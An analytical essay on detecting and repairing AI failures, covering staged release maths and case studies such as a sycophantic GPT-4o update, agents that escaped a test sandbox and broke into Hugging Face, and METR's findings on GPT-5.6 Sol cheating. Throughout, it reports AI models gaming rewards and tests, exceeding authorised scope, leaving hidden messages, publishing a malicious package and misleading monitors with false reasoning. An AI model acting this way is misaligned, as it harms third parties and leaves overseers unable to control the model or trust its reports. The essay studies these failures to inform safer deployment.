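Developers still have partial remedies. Hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users but not determined ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests looking for indirect signs, such as abuse of a similar model that the developer hosts, or the behaviour of modified versions published by others. It acknowledges that these methods are incomplete, and that identifying marks built into a model are harder to preserve once outsiders can alter the weights.

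Publishing weights can also make some faults easier to find, because more people can examine the model directly. Casper and colleagues credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a system close to the best available. However, nobody has an overview of how people are using a published model, and when a researcher finds a fault in it, nobody can correct every copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this irreversibility makes everything a developer does before release more important.

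### How many failures occur before a repair

Suppose that a system fails once in 10,000 uses and that its developers test it 3,000 times before release. The chance that they see no failure is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3000} \approx 0.74$$

so they will probably miss the fault. A clean result does tell them something. A system that failed once in 1,000 uses would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time, so they can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that. They can't conclude that it is zero.

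The developers then release the system, and people use it a million times a day. It fails 100 times a day. If users report one failure in ten, and the developers need 50 reports to recognise the problem, they detect it after 5 days and 500 failures. They take another 7 days to diagnose and correct it, during which the system fails 700 more times, for a total of 1,200 failures.

If they release it to only 1% of users, it fails once a day and produces one report every ten days. Detection now takes 500 days. By then there have again been 500 failures, but only 7 more occur during the 7-day repair.

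In general, let $N$ be the number of uses per day, $p$ the probability of failure in each use, $r$ the share of failures that people report, $k$ the number of reports needed and $D$ the number of days the repair takes. Then

$$\text{days to detection} = \frac{k}{r\,p\,N}, \qquad \text{total failures} = \frac{k}{r} + p\,N\,D$$

The number of failures before detection, $k/r$, does not depend on how many people use the system. Reducing the scope spreads the same failures over a longer time, and saves only those that would have happened during the repair. How much this helps therefore depends on how common the failure is:

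| Failure rate | Scope | Time to detection | Failures before detection | Failures during repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Full | 5 days | 500 | 700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 500 days | 500 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | Full | 72 minutes | 500 | 70,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 5 days | 500 | 700 |

For the common failure, starting with 1% of users prevents over 98% of the harm and delays detection by only five days. Developers would almost certainly have seen a failure this common in 3,000 tests, but only if the tests resembled real use.

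The fixed threshold of 50 reports is a simplification, because developers have to pick out the genuine reports from unrelated complaints. Suppose that at full scope there are 100 unrelated complaints and 10 genuine reports a day. After $t$ days, there are $10t$ genuine reports, while chance variation in the number of unrelated complaints is about $\sqrt{100t}$. The genuine reports reach twice that variation after 4 days and 400 failures. At 1% scope, the same calculation gives 400 days and again 400 failures.

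A smaller scope helps more when harm takes time to appear. If each failure shows its effects only after 30 days, as a hospital infection might, a full release produces another 3,000 failures before the effects of the first one appear, compared with 30 for a 1% release.

### What staged release buys and what it costs

In a staged release, developers give a system to a small group first and expand access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI has long defended gradual deployment partly by arguing that it avoids situations with only "one shot to get it right". By the calculation above, a small first stage is of limited use against rare failures if developers only wait for complaints. It is much more useful if they watch closely, which is easier with few users.

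With 10,000 uses a day, for example, they might check every session automatically, catch 90% of failures and investigate once they have found five. This takes between five and six days, during which about 6 failures occur. Another 7 occur during the repair, for a total of about 13, compared with 507 when they waited for users to complain.

They can also use their test results to decide how large the first stage should be, the kind of partial prediction Croy had in mind. After 3,000 clean tests, a failure rate of nearly 1 in 1,000 is still plausible. At that rate, a 7-day repair would allow 7,000 failures at full scope and 70 at 1%. If 70 is bearable and 7,000 is not, they should start small. Thirty days at 1% scope, with reliable checks on every use and no failures, would lower the highest plausible rate to about 1 in 100,000. They could then expect at most about 10 failures a day from a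 full release.

Delaying the full release of a better system can do more harm than releasing it with an undiscovered fault. Suppose the new system replaces an older one that fails three times in 10,000 uses. During a month at 1% scope, the older system still handles the other 990,000 daily uses and causes about 5,900 more failures than the new one would have.

Developers also learn from a deployment stage only how the system they tested behaves with the people who used it. If the first users are all employees, a failure that mainly affects children won't appear. If developers replace the system every month, no version will produce enough reports to reveal a fault that takes 500 days to detect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "control lag" for changes to a deployed system that come faster than people can assess them and respond. It adds that safeguards won't necessarily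 fail as a result, because existing restrictions may cover a change and developers can postpone it.

Casper and colleagues recommend partial access before a full open release, so that developers can observe unexpected uses and change their plans. Developers can't return to partial access once they publish the weights. If a model were used a million times a day and 90% of that use moved to a corrected version after a week, people would still run the old version 100,000 times a day. At one failure per 10,000 uses, it would fail about 10 times a day for as long as that use continued.

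### Four cases and their dates

Four cases involving OpenAI show how far apart a failure, its detection, its disclosure and its repair can be.

| Case | Failure | Detection by OpenAI | Disclosure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o update | From 24 April 2025 | 27 April | Within days; longer account on 2 May | First measure on 27 April, rollback from 28 April |
| Long-horizon model | During internal use, before 20 July 2026 | During the same internal use | 20 July | Access restored some weeks before 20 July |
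| Hugging Face intrusion | From 11 July 2026, with first signs in May | 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July, by OpenAI on 21 July | Still under way on 26 August |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Known by August | To the government on 10 September | No date given |

### The sycophantic update to GPT‑4o

An update to GPT‑4o made it flatter users, confirm their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It began the full rollback on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), and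 with so much use the fault became obvious within days.

The update's sycophancy was largely the result of a specification error. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the reward used in training departed from them.

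OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs ratings, which were also part of the new reward, so the trial was not an independent check. Users reported few of the failures, and some failures probably counted as successes, so a larger trial judged in the same way might have looked just as good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

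The rollback restored the earlier model, but it could not undo anything that people had done on the faulty model's advice.

### The long-horizon model

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work on a single problem for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured. In one, the model was supposed to post the results of an experiment only to an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them to a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet.

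The model took about an hour to find a way out, while earlier models had stopped without finding one. Running time is part of deployment scope, and short tests can miss failures that take a long time to develop. Small risks at each step also add up over a long run.

The model had two conflicting instructions, which is a fault in the task's specification, but containment should have stopped it from acting on the wrong one. There was also a failure of learning, as OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained this one to remember them better. The company also built new tests from the failures it had seen and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones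 they missed to be of low severity.

By OpenAI's own account, this repair cycle worked. The company saw the failures because it was monitoring the model's few users, and it could pause access at once. It reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks after it restored access. But the replays did not exactly recreate the original situations, and a few weeks of limited use provide little evidence about rare failures.

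Even here, OpenAI could not undo everything. It quickly closed the model's public submission, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite its method. The leak did little harm, and arguably some good, but OpenAI could not have taken back dangerous information either.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained credentials and some private data. OpenAI gives its account of the causes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

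Part of the fault lay in the specification, because the training reward reinforced behaviour that nobody wanted. OpenAI names cheating as a primary driver of the intrusion, since the agents were looking for solutions online. It also found that complex forms of cheating became more common, and were then reinforced, during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model. The evaluation added to the pressure because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the intrusion, 93% came from those 198.

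However, the evaluation's scoring does not fully explain the agents' behaviour. Most already had the answer that the evaluation required, but they continued because they had read a public version of the scoring code, which also checked how a system had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the further intrusion earned them nothing. The rough test of comparing bad behaviour with the reward it earned would therefore suggest a failure of learning, even if a faulty reward in earlier training had produced the habit.

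Containment and the handling of early signs also failed. On 12 May, an agent left a message for other agents in a place where it should not have been able to. An OpenAI team noticed such messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand their significance. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages but did not fix the cause, and let the evaluations resume. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

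Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that it already had.

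The account of what OpenAI knew in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. The company commissioned two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident, but asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report is still fairly damaging to the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from it that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

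Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but it could not make the exposed data private again. Agents had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and deleting the public copy would not delete any copies that other people had made.

The evaluation had no customers, so its scope was tiny when measured by number of users. But the agents ran for a long time, in large numbers, on infrastructure that turned out to have a path to the internet, and with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In later tests, the company found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Its monitors covered most internal use of coding agents but not these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day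 before the intrusion. This may be optimistic, because the company has since improved its monitors knowing what had happened.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. The dates don't show whether the specification, containment or something else was at fault, which depends on what the agent had been told to do and what should have stopped it. If the agent read any patient's records, later repairs can't undo that.

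The delay matters for repair even if OpenAI corrected its own system promptly, because an incident the developer can see may be invisible to everyone else. The operator of a breached system can't look for damage, close the way in or warn the people affected until someone tells them about the breach. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) mentions the breach as an example of the risks of underreporting, and warns that European reporting duties also have important limits.

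### Whether slow adoption leaves time for repair

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people will adopt AI over decades, as they did electricity, and most slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. If they are right, AI will be deployed in stages even if no one plans it that way.

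"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes a product's availability from its use. A company can put software online for everyone in a day, but people and organisations take years to change how they work. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand on the last.

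Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to specification errors. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it takes this literally, ignoring traffic laws and trying to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so an overly literal system would fail early, when the harm was still small.

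This reasoning fits a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic program better than it fits the GPT‑4o update. Slow adoption limits how quickly a new kind of product spreads, but not how quickly an update changes a product that people already use. People had taken years to adopt ChatGPT, but a new version with a new fault could then reach all of them in two days. No organisation had decided to trust ChatGPT with important personal matters, either. OpenAI wrote afterwards that people had started using it for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier.

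Early tests also have to reveal the error, and people have to act on what they see. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also note that harm is much easier to trace to its source with vehicles than with social media, where the research is still disputed. A slow rollout leaves more time for repair, but the extra time doesn't help if nobody can trace the harm.

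Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI risk arises mainly during deployment and much less during development. But the Hugging Face intrusion happened during an internal evaluation, before anyone outside OpenAI could have decided whether to adopt the main model involved. Helen Toner of the Georgetown research centre CSET argued in a Fortune opinion piece, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), that oversight must therefore extend beyond pre-release tests to the systems that companies use internally.

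The intrusion is also relevant to two of their more specific predictions. They expected that agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long time would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The agents in the intrusion were both ineffective and dangerous, because they gained nothing on the evaluation and still broke into another company. The essay also expects a misbehaving system to be shut down immediately, but almost eight weeks passed between the first observations in late May and the alert in July. The case of the long-horizon model supports their view better, because OpenAI paused the model after seeing its failures.

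In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published two months before the intrusion, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that slow adoption supports their view of AI's effect on jobs, while their view of misuse rests on the balance between attack and defence. They write that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. The same is true of an agent that escapes from a test. In both essays, they propose responding to misuse with resilience, which means strengthening the systems that an attack would reach, such as hospitals and power grids, and helping them recover. They acknowledge that governments have so far done too little of this.

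The intrusion partly supports the argument for resilience. Hugging Face discovered the attack and revoked the credentials without knowing whose agents were responsible, so its defences did not depend on OpenAI noticing the attack. But Hugging Face responded only after the agents had taken data, and it is a technology company with its own security staff. A small clinic with the same software flaws might not have noticed the attack at all.

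## How the capability of the system affects detection and repair

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were good at finding flaws in software. Weaker agents with the same faulty training would probably have stayed stuck inside their test. Many researchers expect this to be a general pattern, in which specifications become harder to repair by trial and error as systems become more capable. Their argument has four premises:

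1. A stronger optimiser finds more gaps between the specification and the intended behaviour.
2. Evaluators have more trouble recognising its exploits, meaning the behaviour that earns reward through such gaps.
3. It can often tell a test from real use, and may behave differently in the two.
4. Its failures cost more.

The evidence for these premises is uneven, and one can be true where another is false.

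### Whether stronger optimisers find more gaps

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of a language model trained on a partly wrong reward:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Here $q$ is how acceptable an answer really is, and $s$ is a feature, such as a confident tone, that raters rewarded although it is unrelated to quality. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the reward $r$ tracks quality. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and rescales, so a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation.

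Suppose a model's answers are initially sound 45% of the time, confident but wrong 5% of the time, and obviously poor 50% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a sound answer scores 0.4, a confident but wrong answer scores 0.6, and an obviously poor answer scores 0.

| Strength of optimisation ($1/\lambda$) | Sound | Confident but wrong | Obviously poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 21% | 10% |
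| 10 | 54% | 45% | 1% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% | 0% |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly removes poor answers. After that, the model can score higher only by replacing sound answers with confident wrong ones. If $\alpha$ were 0.6, sound answers would score highest and stronger optimisation would keep improving the model. The premise therefore holds only where some unwanted behaviour scores higher than the wanted behaviour.

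Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the premise in four simulations. Their agents controlled cars on a highway, set social distancing rules in an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for training, each different from a "true" reward that they used only for scoring. They then increased the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

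For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size. On the highway, for example, the true reward favoured short journeys, while one proxy favoured a high average speed. Small networks let their car merge from the ramp, which slowed the traffic a little, but large networks stopped it on the ramp. If 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and a merging car slows everyone to 27, the average speed is 27. If the car stays stopped on the ramp, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, so the proxy is higher even though that car never completes its journey.

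Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. More training on one Riverraid proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it, much as in the table above. Finer control over the cars' acceleration also lowered the true reward, and better infection data in the epidemic lowered it slightly. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, even in the trained agents, so a designer who checked the correlation would have had little warning.

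Four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew. One rewarded the plane in Riverraid for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew the plane better, survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints.

The results also depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, a larger network kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low by imposing restrictions early. It scored badly because the true reward included the political damage from restricting people before they could see a reason for it, but a health minister might have been very pleased with the policy.

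Today's language models are far larger than these networks, but they exploit gaps too. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reward hacking, another name for such exploits, becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

However, newer models sometimes misbehave less. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Its model Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. In a similar test by OpenAI, GPT‑5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and the more capable GPT‑6 Astra never did.

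These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, who varied the agents' capability but kept the faulty reward fixed. AI companies change both the capability and the reward between models. Greater capability makes more exploits possible, but better training can still make exploitation less frequent.

### Whether evaluators can still recognise the exploits

A strong optimiser's exploit can be easy to notice. For example, an evaluator would miss a car that sits on a ramp forever only if they looked at average speed alone.

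Automatic detection was less reliable in these simulations. Pan and colleagues built programs that compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller network that a person had checked, and flagged large differences. They scored each program by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One program scored 89% on a traffic task and 45% on the epidemic task. Another scored 88% on the epidemic task but 57% on a different traffic task. Every program did badly on at least one task, though the scores are imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

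Even when evaluators recognise an exploit, it can spoil their measurements. METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. While METR was testing GPT‑5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

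METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure is about level with that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

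The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators leave those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below, equal to or above 20 hours, respectively.

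METR wanted to know whether the model could have found the answers honestly, but it could not learn this under any of these rules from runs in which the model stole them. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

Capable models can also produce reasoning that misleads a monitor. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured. In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated, despite plenty of evidence that it was real. When Anthropic later replayed the incident to a monitor that reads such reasoning, the monitor accepted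 this claim and raised no alarm. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

### Whether systems behave differently under test

Holden Karnofsky explains why good test results may not mean much in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). He wishes that testing AI were like testing cars. Companies crash test cars and try new ones on quiet roads, and if they miss a fault, the worst case is usually a few accidents followed by a recall. He sees four difficulties for AI:

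- *The Lance Armstrong problem.* Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, but he was hiding a sophisticated doping programme. A model that behaves well in tests may also be good at concealment.
- *The King Lear problem.* Lear gave his kingdom to two daughters who flattered him until they had power over him. Developers see how a system behaves while they control it, and can't safely test what it would do if it could take control from them.
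- *The lab mice problem.* The systems available for study may lack the abilities that cause the worst failures, just as mice lack many features of human patients.
- *The first contact problem.* Nobody has dealt with systems far more capable than people, so methods that work on human-like systems might stop working without any outward sign.

Karnofsky's "lab mice problem" is the difficulty of studying dangerous behaviour in AI systems that are too weak to show it. In 2022 he could find little evidence of systems that deceived their supervisors, but he expected the problem to be temporary. It has since eased. METR now says GPT‑5.6 Sol tends to conceal misbehaviour, so researchers can study concealment directly.

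The Lance Armstrong problem is still serious because a fall in flags can reflect either better behaviour or worse detection. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks and monitors catch 80% of these cases, so they flag 8% of tasks. If they flag only 4% after retraining, the model may be misbehaving half as often, or it may be misbehaving just as often while the monitors catch only 40% of cases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT‑6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT‑5.6 Sol in a simulation of internal coding work, and that its reasoning was also less monitorable. The fall from 48% to zero in the other test suggests that the improvement was at least partly real, since that test looked at where the model went.

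GPT‑5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour reassures METR, because a developer that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch worse tendencies too. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to evade detection. METR argues that a drop in observed misbehaviour means little unless evaluators know why it happened, and that they need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

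Karnofsky compares the King Lear problem to Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to limit emissions only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators discovered this partly by testing cars on real roads, but no one should give an AI system a real chance to take over to see what it does.

Anthropic ran into a milder version of this problem. In its simulated exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure might overstate how often they would do so in reality. But Mythos 5 had given the same justification on the real internet. When researchers edited the record of that incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

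In July 2026, Anthropic treated these incidents mainly as operational failures, largely because it believed the models' reasoning about a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. The company had recognised the incidents as failures but misidentified their cause.

This evidence shows that capable models reason about whether they are being tested, which makes test results harder to interpret. It does not show that they behave well in tests in order to be released. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents.

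### Whether failures cost more

Mythos 5 needed considerable skill to do harm. It found a disposable email service, opened an account on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. A weaker model might have stopped when it couldn't register an email address.

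Capability sets only an upper limit on the damage a system can do. The actual damage also depends on what the system can access. A highly capable system with few permissions can do less harm than a mediocre one that controls a hospital's insulin pumps. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

The premises can also pull in opposite directions. Let $a$ be the share of tasks in which a system misbehaves, $d$ the share of those cases that people catch in time, and $c$ the cost of each case they miss. The expected cost per task is

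$$a\,(1-d)\,c$$

Suppose an older system misbehaves in 1% of tasks, people catch 80% of these cases, and each missed case does 1 unit of harm. The expected harm per task is 0.002 units. A more capable successor misbehaves in only 0.25% of tasks, but people catch half of the cases and each missed one does 10 units of harm. The expected harm is now 0.0125 units per task, about six times as high. If each missed case still did 1 unit of harm, the successor would be safer than the older system. Developers usually publish something like the rate of misbehavior, but they can't judge the overall effect without estimates of how often people catch it and how much harm each missed case does.

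### Understanding what people left unsaid

More capable systems may also make specifications easier to get right. A vacuum cleaner trained only on a reward for collecting dirt has no information about rugs, but a language model can infer from its training text that the owner wants her rugs intact, so she can leave more out of the specification. OpenAI claims that GPT‑6 Astra understands users' intentions substantially better than earlier models did.

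However, a system can represent what someone wants without acting on it, so better understanding helps only if training makes the system use it. For example, GPT‑5.6 Sol could presumably work out that METR did not want it to extract a hidden answer, but it extracted the answer anyway.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that developers could fall behind on safety even if everyone wanted safe systems, especially if capability grows quickly, because markets and institutions adapt slowly and the technical work takes time. It does find some truth in the view that safety will improve along with other abilities, since people won't pay for agents they can't trust with important work.

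### Automated repair

Capable systems can also do some of the repair work themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in smaller language models. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind of failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

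On each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. This made it harder for the agents to succeed by exploiting one test. The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's other abilities.

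The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best-scoring method for each failure also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the comparison was not fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflected luck.

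The repairs may have had side effects that the checks missed. All ten repaired models scored lower on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. None of these models failed the check, which could reliably reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

All ten failures were also visible before the agents started, because people had already recognised them and built benchmarks for them. The study therefore shows that automation can shorten diagnosis and correction, but provides much less evidence about detection. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that some may appear only in tasks that take days, which makes each round of testing slow. They did not test whether the repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks.

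Another experiment used a weaker model to repair a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for developers who hope to use current models to correct future ones, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it repaired.

### Early attempts at concealment

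AI safety researcher Sam Marks has argued that AI systems may behave deceptively before they can deceive people competently. Developers would then see clumsy attempts first and have some chances to learn from them.

The automated researchers provide some support for this. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. But in ten it copied a benchmark's format while trying to evade the monitor, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some methods involved more than one of these. The agents wrote these plans in their reasoning, where a monitor could read them. None of the attempts to copy a format or mislead a reviewer produced a top-three result.

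The monitor could count only the cheating it detected, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Clumsy attempts to cheat are useful only if developers correct their cause, because merely penalising the attempts they catch would select for those they miss.

### The shelving of GPT‑6.1 Astra

Internal tests can still catch faults in very capable models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. The public had never had access to the model, so OpenAI could withhold it without having to repair any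 harm to customers.

GPT‑6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This improvement may be connected to its faults. An agent that keeps trying will finish more difficult tasks, but it will also more often reach a point where the only way forward is one nobody authorised. GPT‑6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test of this behaviour therefore did not guarantee that GPT‑6.1 Astra would stay within scope.

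OpenAI had good reason to look for such faults, since it had built that test after the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic had no comparable warning before its own incidents. Its audits before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, because Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs of simulation and signs of reality. It has now added one.

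## Gradual and abrupt gains in capability

When developers repair one model, they hope the lessons will help with the next. For example, OpenAI built its test of whether models go beyond authorised targets after the Hugging Face intrusion, then used it on GPT‑6 Astra. The value of such lessons depends on how much the next model differs from the last and how soon it arrives. Researchers usually discuss this by asking whether AI progress is "continuous", but they use that word for at least three separate claims.

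### Three claims that people call continuity

- *Smooth scaling.* Capability does not jump as long as its inputs, such as computing power, data and research effort, grow steadily.
- *Slow progress.* Capability changes little from one month or year to the next.
- *Stable failures.* The kinds of failure that systems produce do not change suddenly as the systems improve.

Each of these can be true when the others are false. Suppose doubling the research effort always doubles the length of task a system can complete. If people double their effort once a year, progress is fairly slow. If AI systems take over the research and double the effort every month, task length grows 4,096-fold in a year, even though each doubling of effort still only doubles task length. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even "slow takeoff" can describe something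 very fast. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined it as a future in which the economy doubles over four years, growing by about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year.

Progress can also be slow when scaling is not smooth. A company that adds 10% to its computing power every year might see no gain for four years, then find that its system handles tasks twice as long after the fifth increase. That gain is abrupt relative to the added computing power, but one doubling in five years leaves plenty of time for repairs.

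An AI system can keep failing in the same way after a sudden gain in capability. If a new algorithm made the cleaning robot ten times faster overnight, the robot might still tip out its bin to vacuum up the same dirt again. Its owner would have ten times the mess, but she would recognise the fault at once, and the old repair would work.

Failures can change abruptly while everything else changes gradually. This happened with some of Pan and colleagues' agents when their networks reached a certain size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a language model's average error on its training text falls smoothly, while its performance on a particular task can change sharply with a small increase in size or training. Parts of the network can also take on specialised roles quickly during training, and these internal changes don't always coincide with changes in behaviour. An engineer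 who watched only the average error would have no warning of these changes.

If scaling is smooth, developers can predict roughly how capable the next system will be. If progress is slow, they have time to finish a repair before that system arrives. If failures are stable, the repair will probably still work on it.

### OpenAI's argument and the replies to it

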